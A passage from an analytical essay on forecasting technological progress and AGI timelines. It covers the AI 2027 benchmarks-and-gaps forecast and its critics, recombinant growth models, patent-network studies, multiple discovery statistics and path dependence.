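Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite Branwen's essay and compare research to crossing a foggy forest where a single unblocked path is enough. They answer, in effect, that the paths share a bottleneck, because transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors. They put the chance of a better replacement at about 0.3%, multiplying 20% for inventing one, 5% for it being ten times better, and 30% for scaling it up in time. They are probably right about transistors. But the real requirement is cheap AI labour, and better algorithms can provide that without a new kind of chip,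 which by their own account is the most likely way for it to happen.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast also uses a list of requirements, but it adds up times instead of multiplying probabilities. It supported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 in which AI progress accelerates sharply in 2027. The forecast estimates when the first *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

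The forecasters call their preferred method *benchmarks-and-gaps*. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. They estimate when an AI will score 1.5, roughly what they think the best human could achieve in eight hours. The leading model in early 2025 scored about 0.6, and a curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

They then list what would still separate that AI from a superhuman coder, and estimate how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates using the same list. The median estimates, in months, were:

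| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Each milestone repeats the previous one and adds a difficulty, so by definition an AI can't pass them out of order. The times can therefore be added, as long as each estimate covers only the work that remains after the previous milestone. Estimating each skill from scratch and adding the results would count the same work several times. The forecasters tried to avoid this. For example, they made the gap for interacting projects small because an AI that can handle huge codebases would already have most of the necessary skills.

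Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to 42.5 months. The model's simulation repeatedly draws a length for each gap from a wide range rather than using that total directly. The drawn lengths have a correlation of 0.7, so if one gap turns out to be hard, the others probably will too. Long and short gaps therefore cancel out less often, which widens the range of possible dates.

The simulation then converts months of progress at the 2024 pace into calendar time. AI speeds up the research as the gaps close, and Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. The simulation also slows the growth of computing power from 2029 and allows for companies having better models internally than they have released.

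The resulting median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering factors outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy, the forecasters moved their medians to 2030, 2028 and 2033. The ranges were wide, with Lifland's 80% interval for the model running from 2025 to beyond 2050.

FutureSearch used the same structure as Lifland but got a median about three years later, so the individual estimates matter. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch says the biggest disagreement was over feedback. Companies train coding models with quick checks, such as automated tests, but a project that takes a person six months may have none. Schwarz doubts that building an AI to do such work could take much less than six months if researchers need that long to produce examples or verify the results.

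But one structural assumption, the speed-ups from AI research, matters at least as much as all of FutureSearch's larger gaps. When a computational physicist reran the original code without those speed-ups, Lifland's median moved about four years later.

The same critic objected to much of the model's construction. The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores assumed a maximum of 2.0, well above the best human, and a fit without that assumption suggested scores had nearly peaked. In any case, the simulation used the forecasters' own date ranges instead of the curve. The estimates for the later gaps concern systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can check them against data.

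The critic's most serious objection was about how task length grows. The forecasters gave a 40% to 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months. AI could then handle infinitely long tasks in under four years, whether it started from tasks of fifteen minutes or a nanosecond. The objection matters less for benchmarks-and-gaps than for the simpler method of extending METR's trend, because benchmarks-and-gaps stops extrapolating at tasks of about a month and the rest of its forecast depends on the other gaps.

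Lifland accepted several of the corrections and paid the critic a $500 bounty. He still maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and he challenged critics to produce a better model. That challenge is fair when a decision depends on the date, but it doesn't make the estimates better supported. The authors later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

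They also kept revising the forecast. In May 2025, changes that included stronger diminishing returns to research moved Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. In December 2025, they reported a coding error that had exaggerated the speed-ups and shifted the forecast by about nine months, and they replaced the approach with the AI Futures Model.

A different objection, which would apply to any list of gaps however good the code, is that people are bad at knowing what a task requires, so when AI crosses the gaps they have named, they discover new ones. Chess is the usual example, because some people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. Lifland agreed that this history should worry forecasters, but replied that most earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal than RE-Bench is from superhuman coding.

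The model allows for this problem with its "anything else" row. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for it, with an 80% interval of 1 to 30 months, while FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months, with an interval of 2 to almost 59. Schwarz thought communication between agents was the most likely thing to fill that time, since they would have to agree on what to try first, divide up the work, and fit the pieces back together.

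## Are new technologies unlocked or recombined?

A forecast like Lifland and Jurkovic's starts from a goal and works backwards to what the goal requires. Theories of recombination start from the parts people already have and work forwards to how many new things people could make from them, without naming any of those things in advance.

The economist W. Brian Arthur is probably the best-known advocate of the recombination view. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) quotes a 2006 passage in which Arthur and Wolfgang Polak write that new technologies "are never created from nothing". People build them from existing components, and each can then become a component itself. A laser, for example, requires highly reflective optical cavities, a material pure enough to amplify light, and a supply of light at specific wavelengths. According to *On Singularities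 and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Arthur conjectured that this process explains why invention has accelerated since the industrial revolution.

*Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, every one of which broke down into a combination. But we can describe almost anything complicated as a combination of simpler things, so describing inventions this way becomes informative only when someone counts the combinations.

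The biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term *adjacent possible* for everything people could make in one step from what already exists. In the tech tree of the 1991 game *Civilization*, the adjacent possible starts as the seven advances with no prerequisites. Each discovery removes one advance from this set and may add a few others. But the designers fixed the chart beforehand, and most combinations of advances lead to nothing. If instead any two technologies might combine, the adjacent possible grows much faster than the stock of technologies.

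### Counting the pairs

Each of n ideas can pair with n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1) pairings. This counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs.

Most combinations will be useless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones repeats a story about an early seminar where Paul Romer presented calculations of this kind. George Akerlof reportedly agreed that the number was huge, but asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream.

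In the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Matt Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation research, supposes that 1% of pairs work and that each success joins the stock of ideas. Rounding down each time, the process goes like this:

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
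| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

For three rounds the stock grows by about half each time. In round 7 it grows almost 88-fold.

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built the economic model behind this example. He compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. His main conclusion was that potential ideas become so abundant that growth is limited instead by people's capacity to process them into something usable.

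Suppose each test costs $1 million. Round 6 would cost about $1.6 trillion, less than a tenth of the $21 trillion US economy of 2020. Round 7 would cost $153 trillion, about seven times the whole economy. From then on, nobody can test every pair, and progress depends on how much money goes into testing. New technologies raise income, some of that income pays for more research, and growth settles to a steady exponential rate.

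All this assumes that the 1% stays at 1%. If combining ideas keeps getting harder, growth in Weitzman's model can stop, and if it keeps getting easier, growth can become infinite. Weitzman could establish which conditions lead to each outcome, but not which conditions actually hold.

Clancy also describes a 2019 model by Roger Koppl, Kauffman and two colleagues that needs no deliberate research. People tinker at random with whatever is around them and now and then combine two or more objects into something useful. Growth is slow for a very long time and then very fast, so Koppl and colleagues argue that an industrial revolution had to happen somewhere eventually. The model doesn't imply that it had to involve steam engines, so someone could accept that the acceleration was inevitable and still reject the claim that inventions come in a fixed order.

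### Looking for the best combination

A light bulb is better than a candle, but sorting ideas into useful and useless ignores that difference. Jones therefore gives each combination its own productivity and assumes that people use only the best one they have found. He also assumes that the distribution of productivity has a *thin upper tail*, meaning that excellent combinations are extremely rare. On a standard bell curve centred on zero, for example, one combination in two scores above 0, about one in six above 1, and fewer than one in three million above 5.

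The mathematics is simplest for an exponential tail, where the chance that a random combination beats x is e^(−θx), for some constant θ. After researchers have tried K combinations, about one new combination in K would typically beat the best score so far, Z. Setting e^(−θZ) = 1/K gives Z = (ln K)/θ. To double Z, researchers therefore have to square the total number of combinations they have tried, for example from a thousand to a million.

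Exponential growth in the number of combinations can't keep up with this for long. But Jones allows a combination, like a recipe, to have any number of ingredients. Each of N ingredients is either included or not, so there are 2^N recipes, and doubling N squares the number of recipes. This growth is fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Substituting K = 2^N gives Z = (N ln 2)/θ, so productivity rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If that number grows by 2% a year, productivity does too. With a thinner tail that falls as e^(−x²), productivity grows by 1% a year, which is slower but still exponential.

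But somebody has to evaluate all those recipes, and just 266 ingredients give about 10⁸⁰ of them, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Clancy says that if every test used resources, progress in Jones's model would slow down, because resources grow only exponentially. He reads Jones as assuming that researchers use no resources to sort through the possibilities, only to develop the promising ones. Clancy compares this with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that useless combinations never even occur to an inventor.

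This seems true of experts, but it fits badly with another of Jones's assumptions. In his model, each recipe's productivity is independent of every other's, so experience with a thousand similar recipes would not help an expert predict how productive the next one will be. Intuition can narrow the search only if similar combinations tend to have similar value.

AI might do some of the sorting. Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, question the common belief that AI can automate discovery by exploring combinations efficiently, which they trace to recombinant growth theory. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl argue that no AI, however good, could search all the combinations once there are enough ideas. They are surely right, but inventors have never searched all the combinations either, so we can't infer much from this limit about when AI would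 stop speeding up discovery.

In Jones's model, each new best idea is only a small improvement, so steady growth requires more good ideas every year. An earlier model by Samuel Kortum, which assumes a thicker tail, needs only a constant flow, such as 40,000 valuable ideas in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Yearly patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which favours Jones, but they would also have risen if people had become more willing to patent and publish.

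### What inventors combine

US patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it novel, choosing from about 161,000 codes. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) treated each code as a component and each set of codes as a combination, and tracked both in patents from 1790 to 2010.

Youn and colleagues found that 77% of patents combined at least two codes. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. About 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and this share hardly changed in almost two centuries, but new codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870. They conclude that invention comes almost entirely from combining existing technologies.

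The slowdown in new components is probably smaller than it looks. When the patent office creates a code, it also relabels the older patents that fit, so a component that examiners first recognised in 1950 might first appear in the data in a patent from 1860. The codes also cover only what is new about an invention. A patent for a better electric kettle needn't have a code for electricity, so the codes aren't a list of prerequisites.

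Not every study finds the same steady split. Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which the share of patents with a novel combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades, so the constant 60% may depend on how researchers define a combination.

Inventors don't choose combinations at random. Youn and colleagues estimated in their preprint that when there were 10,000 codes, a random search would have had about a one in 10,000 chance of picking the same combination twice, far below the 40% reuse in the record. Inventors also often combine related technologies. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes come from the same broad class. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, a breakthrough, had 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

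Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, used citations from later patents to measure how useful inventions were. Inventions with unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more. If only the best result counts, as in Jones's model, trying unfamiliar ones can still be the better choice, even though the results are usually worse. The games leave out this uncertainty, because a player who spends the required resources on research always gets the technology.

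### Can a map of dependencies predict anything?

If technologies build on one another, a map of past links should help forecasters. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation network*, built such a map from 1.8 million US patents. When patents in one field cite patents in another, the cited field is "upstream". The map used only citations from 1975 to 1994. Combined with the growth of patenting in upstream fields, it strongly predicted downstream patenting after 1995.

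The links have a direction, much like the arrows in a tech tree. For instance, patents in computer peripherals drew more on computer communications than the reverse, according to *Innovation network*, VoxEU's summary of the research. But Kerr (2016), describing *Innovation network*, adds that advances rarely have much effect on very distant fields.

One objection is that a field's patenting is easy to predict without a map of the links between fields, because a field with many patents this year usually has many next year. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) therefore focuses on changes in patenting. In its model, a field grows faster when the fields it draws on grow faster.

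They illustrate it with two fields, each of which takes half its knowledge from the other. If research effort grows by 2% a year in field A and 5% in field B, knowledge grows by 2.75% in A and 4.25% in B. Raising A's research growth to 4% speeds up both, to 4.25% in A and 4.75% in B. A link here means that progress in one field speeds up progress in the other, which is a weaker claim than saying that one unlocks the other by making its progress possible.

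Pichler and colleagues fitted the network model to patents from 1947 to 2002 and then forecast each year from 2003 to 2017 for about 650 fields. Its average error was about 20 percentage points lower than that of a standard statistical model that uses only a field's own past. For example, if a field produced 100 patents and the standard model predicted 150, a 20-point improvement would mean predicting 130. The network model did better in 63% of fields but significantly worse in 18%. When the researchers also supplied the future growth of neighbouring fields, which no real forecaster would have, the average improvement was 28 points.

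This is decent evidence that links between technologies help predict the future. It doesn't help much with the question of unlocks, because Pichler and colleagues kept the list of fields fixed and so couldn't forecast a new one. Their formula multiplies together the knowledge in all the supporting fields, so a field that depended on an empty one would make no progress, just as in a tech tree. But every field in the data already had patents, so the forecasts never tested that case.

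Maps of technological fields also contain loops, which a tech tree can't have. *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) looked at self-reinforcing groups of fields, where progress in one field helps others in the group. Fields in these groups averaged about twice as many patent applications as fields outside them at the start of the period studied, and ten times as many by 2011.

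Predicting which fields will combine for the first time is closer to predicting an invention. In *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*, Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) studied the 95,703 possible pairs of 438 patent classes. By 2015, inventors had connected 63,696 of these pairs. Kwon and colleagues scored each pair every year, giving higher scores to pairs whose classes were common and appeared in similar contexts.

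The model flagged 84% of the pairs that eventually connected at some point before they did. That high rate partly reflects a loose threshold, which let through roughly the top third of pairs each year. At any given time, about 20,000 flagged pairs had not yet connected. The model also failed to predict 26% of the connections in the year before they happened, including many between pairs that had looked promising earlier. As in Fleming's study, the surprising connections did worse on average, and their outcomes were harder to predict.

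### Asking language models for the prerequisites

All these maps connect whole fields. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, 2026) is closer to a tech tree for individual ideas. Jansen used a language model to extract the contributions of 655,000 open-access papers and identify the earlier contributions that each contribution built on. The resulting graph has 6 million contributions and 36 million prerequisite links. Jansen had two other models check 250 of the links, and one rated 4% as errors and the other 12%.

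Jansen then tested whether language models could identify prerequisites themselves. For each problem, a model received the description of a target contribution and 100 candidates from the graph, and had to rank the candidates with the real prerequisites first. Jansen chose wrong candidates that were similar to the target and no newer than it.

*Mean average precision* measures how good such rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1. Each real prerequisite in a ranking gets a fraction, which is the share of candidates from the top of the list through that prerequisite that are real prerequisites. The ranking's score is the average of these fractions. If a problem has three real prerequisites and the model ranks them 2nd, 4th and 7th, the fractions are 1/2, 2/4 and 3/7, so the score is about 0.48. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all the problems.

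The best model Jansen tested, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored 0.48 on 205 problems from papers that came out after its training data ended. Random ranking scored 0.12, and keyword matching scored 0.15. GPT-4o mini, which was about two years old, scored 0.14, so models have improved quickly at this task.

The task gives the models a large advantage over a forecaster, though, because each target's description comes from a finished paper and reveals what the researchers ended up making. Nobody has such a description of AGI. The links also record influence rather than strict necessity, as in Fortier-Dubois's historical tree. Jansen's example is the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, which built on attention mechanisms, word embeddings and earlier models for converting one sequence into another.

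### One recipe or several

Under recombination, a technology can have several recipes. It becomes possible once people have every ingredient (an AND-dependency) of any one recipe (an OR-dependency). A tech tree like the one in *Civilization* is the special case in which every technology has exactly one recipe.

Technologies made by recombination can still have strict prerequisites, but these are rarer, because a component is indispensable only if every way of building the technology uses it. An electric light bulb needs electricity, but it doesn't need a particular filament material. Edison tried thousands, and both carbon and tungsten turned out to work. When LeCun argues that human-level AI requires a world model, he is claiming that every way of building it includes one, which is much harder to establish than the claim that a world model would help.

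Recombination does more to weaken the case for a fixed order. With thousands of pairs to try, two civilizations could start from the same parts and soon have quite different technologies. But the patents suggest that inventors mostly try combinations close to what they know, and that habit could lead people who have never met to the same next step. We can't tell from the number of available pairs which tendency is stronger.

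Whether a new technology counts as an unlock also depends on the model. In Weitzman's model, a combination either works or doesn't, so the first filament that lasts is an unlock. Jones's model treats the same filament as a slightly better entry in a long series of ways to make light. Both descriptions can be accurate, but Jones's is more useful for forecasting when electric light will be cheap enough to replace gas.

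Forecasters would benefit most from knowing how many recipes a typical technology has. They can't get this number directly from patents or papers, because those omit workable recipes that nobody tried.

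## Would others have made the same inventions, in the same order?

Independent inventions are indirect evidence of how many ways there are to build a technology. If people unaware of each other's work keep building the same device, it probably has few good alternatives. If they also invent several devices in the same order, technology may develop in something like a fixed order.

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, argue that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides now, and think the only choice left about full automation is whether to speed it up.

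### The case for a fixed tree

People who think others would have made the same inventions point first to simultaneous discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design.

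Their other argument is based on isolated civilizations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilization had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. Yet according to Barnett and colleagues, both societies had irrigated fields, street grids, the number zero, dyed cotton cloth, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that the problems a society faces often have only one efficient solution.

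The Aztec comparison is weaker than it looks because Spain got zero and writing from other parts of the Old World. The independent cases are therefore the Old World and the New World, a sample of two. The comparison also leaves out iron, gunpowder and ploughs, which the Aztecs lacked.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies with examples of technologies that did not appear when expected or were later lost. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart, but people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas and still used them only to carry goods on their backs. The Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the 14th century. Roman concrete also disappeared for well over a thousand years.

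These examples are good evidence against a tree on which every finished technology stays available and in use. They are weaker evidence against the idea that different people invent the same things, since the Mesoamericans did invent the wheel. Drago's better point about order is that when two technologies are at a similar level, either can come first. For example, people could in principle develop tools for defending computer networks before tools for attacking them.

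Drago also notices that the Mechanize essay makes two different claims. The first is about technology in general. The essay narrows this claim when it discusses nuclear power and human cloning, which governments have restricted. The second claim covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages, and the essay accepts that people can delay even those. Drago calls the result unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a missing technology wasn't important enough or needs more time. That seems right unless someone specifies the advantage and the deadline beforehand. The narrower claim also doesn't address the order of inventions, so someone could believe that full automation will come eventually and still think that people have a lot of control over what comes first.

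### How often do inventors duplicate each other?

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 simultaneous discoveries in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 by 1961. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, makes the same case for technology. He cites a history that names eight inventors of the steamboat, and he argues that people remember Robert Fulton mainly because Fulton obtained a broad patent.

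Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what counts as the same discovery, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. Even with a perfect list of duplicated discoveries, we would not know how many discoveries had only one discoverer. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looks for studies that count both kinds.

In a 1966 survey, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics how worried they were that someone would beat them to their current result. About 1.2% said it had already happened. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

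Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Scientists in this field usually deposit a finished structure in a confidential database before they publish it, so the database records teams that were working on the same protein without knowing about each other. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery.

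The rate is far lower for patents. Until 2013, US law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applicants appeared to have made the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" case to decide who was first. It issued 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy generously counts every decision as a real duplicate and divides the total by the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives 0.02%.

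In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025), who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had tried to make each one. He found them for 105 inventions. In 72 cases, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did.

| What researchers counted | Share with more than one inventor or discoverer |
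|---|---|
| Successful US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | 0.02% |
| Academics' research projects, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970, successes and near-successes | 38% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970, any plausible effort | 55% |

### Why major inventions have more inventors

The most likely explanation for most of this gap is that important problems attract more people. Potter's list contains only inventions that changed history, while most patents protect things that hardly anyone else wanted to make. The protein data support this. Structures that several teams found independently received 26 citations in the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

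Lemley reports that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. Companies rarely sue over worthless patents, which may help explain the figure. A company can also develop a product by itself and infringe a broad patent without having made the same invention.

Potter also used a looser definition that included serious attempts that failed and written descriptions of mechanisms that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a transistor-like device in 1926 but probably never built one, since the materials of the time weren't good enough. Potter still counted it as a second invention of the transistor, which Bell Labs tried to patent in 1948.

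The 22 years between those patents suggest another reason for the gap. A scientist's rival has to finish during the same project, but Potter's inventors could be decades apart. If an invention has a 2.4% chance each year of gaining a second inventor, the chance over 20 years is 1 − 0.976²⁰, or about 38%, which matches Potter's share of successes and near-successes. This calculation illustrates how a small yearly chance can add up over a long enough window. It doesn't estimate the true rate, because his inventions didn't all have a 20-year window.

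Clancy uses similar arithmetic to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. Suppose a project takes a year and has a 2% to 3% chance of a rival publishing it first. If the discoverer drops the project and that chance stays the same each year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. Most such ideas would therefore still be unpublished after two decades.

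The calculation assumes that projects take one year. If they take two, the same risk per project implies a lower yearly rate, and 74% to 82% of ideas stay unfound. The calculation also assumes a constant yearly chance of discovery, but that chance might rise as people learn more about the surrounding subject, or fall as a field moves on. Most importantly, it treats all ideas alike. If an important idea has a 10% chance of discovery each year, it has only a 12% chance of remaining unfound after 20 years.

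Clancy concludes that others would have made the main advances in science and technology, but not necessarily the minor ones. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Potter thinks his count makes this less worrying, since it includes both these inventions and ones whose importance was clear beforehand, and still finds many duplicates. But he hasn't separated the two kinds, and a timeline of inventions can't include something that everybody missed.

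In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated how duplicates and missed ideas can both be common. In his example, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, about 368 apples will have one picker, 264 will have two or more, and 368 will have none. Of the apples that anyone picks, 42% have more than one picker. A high rate of parallel invention therefore doesn't mean that people find every idea as soon as it can be found.

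Scientists don't choose ideas at random. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched 40 million journal articles for breakthroughs made more than once. They used a *disruption index*, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. If 60 later papers cite a new paper but none of its references, 10 cite both, and 30 cite only the references, the new paper's index is (60 − 10)/(60 + 10 + 30) = 0.5.

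They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2. They treated two of these papers as versions of one breakthrough if both had the same most-cited reference, because both had then displaced the same earlier work. A few references had far more such successors than a random process like Price's would produce. Merton's old list had the same pattern.

Li and colleagues take this as support for Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable. It is better evidence that some problems attract many researchers. Sharing a reference doesn't make two discoveries independent. In one of their main examples, they write that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix in 1953, the year James Watson and Francis Crick published theirs. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data, and the two papers appeared in the same issue of *Nature*.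 The other example is more convincing, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing worked separately when they showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in logic.

Potter faced the same problem. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began by reverse-engineering a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter tried to exclude such cases, but he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent, and he didn't exclude inventors merely for having heard of a rival.

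### Did societies acquire technologies in the same order?

Even if every major invention had ten independent inventors, they might all have been working from the same books. To test whether the order of inventions is fixed, we need to compare societies that developed separately.

Anthropologists have looked for a common order with a *Guttman scale*, a method that the sociologist Louis Guttman designed for surveys. Suppose every society acquires religious specialists first, then specialised crafts, then laws on who may own luxuries. Three traits can occur in eight combinations, but this order allows only four: none of the traits, only the first, the first two, or all three. With ten traits, a fixed order allows only 11 of 1,024 combinations. If nearly all societies have one of the allowed combinations, there may well be a common order.

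Robert Carneiro of the American Museum of Natural History did the most ambitious work of this kind in the 1960s. His published analysis covered 100 societies and 354 traits, from metalworking to taxation, and he found enough regularity to propose a general sequence, which includes the three traits above. He also concluded that different parts of a culture develop separately, so a society's economy can advance while its politics stays the same. His result is therefore looser than a single fixed order.

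But Carneiro's choice of traits produced some of the regularity. *Carneiro's global dataset of cultural traits in ethnographic and historical societies* (Hrnčíř, Forkel and Gray, 2026) reports that he looked for traits that seemed likely to fit a scale. He left out traits that societies tend to abandon later or that appear irregularly at all levels of complexity. Undergraduates coded most of the data from books, and a trait marked absent may just be one that nobody mentioned. Hrnčíř and colleagues found the data in the museum's archives in 2022 and have now published it, so other researchers can check how much of the pattern remains with a different selection of traits.

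Carneiro mostly had one snapshot of each society, so he had to infer that widespread traits came before rare ones. *Historical Inferences from Guttman Scales* compares this to an older, discredited method that estimated a custom's age from how far it had spread. It disputes the inference on logical and empirical grounds, after checking 24 typical traits against the actual order in which 40 Mexican communities acquired them. Telephones illustrate the logical problem. More people now have mobile phones than landlines, so a snapshot would wrongly put the mobile phone first.

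Newer databases record how societies changed over time. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, analysed 271 past societies using measures such as population, territory, government, writing and money. A single dimension of overall complexity accounted for 68% of the variation, so these features tend to rise together. Yet societies of quite different types could have similar scores, so societies may develop in the same general direction by different routes.

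Peregrine, an archaeologist, reported in a 2004 review that average political integration has clearly risen over the past 12,000 years, both worldwide and within separate regions. He also warned that comparative studies often choose only places where states or chiefdoms arose. Testing whether a condition leads to a state also requires looking at places that had the condition but never formed a state.

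These studies make it hard to believe that the order of social development is arbitrary. They are weaker evidence about inventions, because many of the traits they cover are institutions and some of the order follows from necessity. For example, a large city needs farmers who produce more food than they eat. To really support Mechanize, the studies would have to show that societies choose the same order when they could have chosen another, and a Guttman scale can't distinguish this from simple prerequisites.

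### When scientists stopped reading each other

Clancy describes two partial experiments in isolation in modern science. In one, the First World War split researchers into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides. Before the war, a typical paper was about as similar to the closest papers from the other side as to the closest papers from its own. During the war, the two sides' topics moved further apart every year.

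If the next step in science were obvious to anyone with the same training, cutting off the mail shouldn't have had this effect. But the war also gave each government its own urgent problems, so isolation may not explain all of the divergence. And the similarity of titles measures what people studied, not what they would eventually have found.

George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how, during the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole subfields around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold, while Americans did much less in those areas than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. Soviet scientists turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

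On the other hand, the arrival of Soviet mathematics after 1990 doesn't seem to have transformed American mathematics as a whole. Clancy notes that the total number of papers and their citations changed little. Americans may have already learned of the most important results, or found them independently. To help settle the question, he suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had an American equivalent.

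### How an early lead can last

Isolation makes people look in different places. Path dependence can also keep them using different technologies after they know about the alternatives, because the value of a technology often depends on how many others use it.

The economist Paul David made the keyboard the standard example in 1985. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept an inferior design in use long after the mechanical reasons for it had gone. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor, and that August Dvorak had been involved in some of the tests. Even if they are right about keyboards, the same mechanism could still work in other cases.

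W. Brian Arthur, the economist behind the modern theory of recombination, described the mechanism mathematically in 1989. In a simplified version, people choose one at a time between technologies A and B, and each gets one extra point of value for every earlier user of the technology they choose. Before counting other users, half of them value A at 10 points and B at 7, while the other half value A at 5 and B at 12. B is better on average, by 9.5 points to 7.5.

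At first, everyone picks their favourite, so the lead changes at random depending on who arrives next. But if B gets four users ahead, even people who prefer A will choose B, since 7 + 4 is more than 10. If A gets eight users ahead, even people who prefer B will choose A. From then on, everyone chooses the technology that is ahead. Starting from zero, the lead reaches eight for A before four for B with probability 4/(4 + 8), so A, the worse technology, wins a third of the time.

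The model leaves out people who see the problem coming and companies that would pay early users to adopt the better product. It also assumes that the advantage of having more users never runs out. Still, it shows that a technology's success doesn't prove it was the only efficient solution, even though someone looking back could easily describe A's victory as inevitable.

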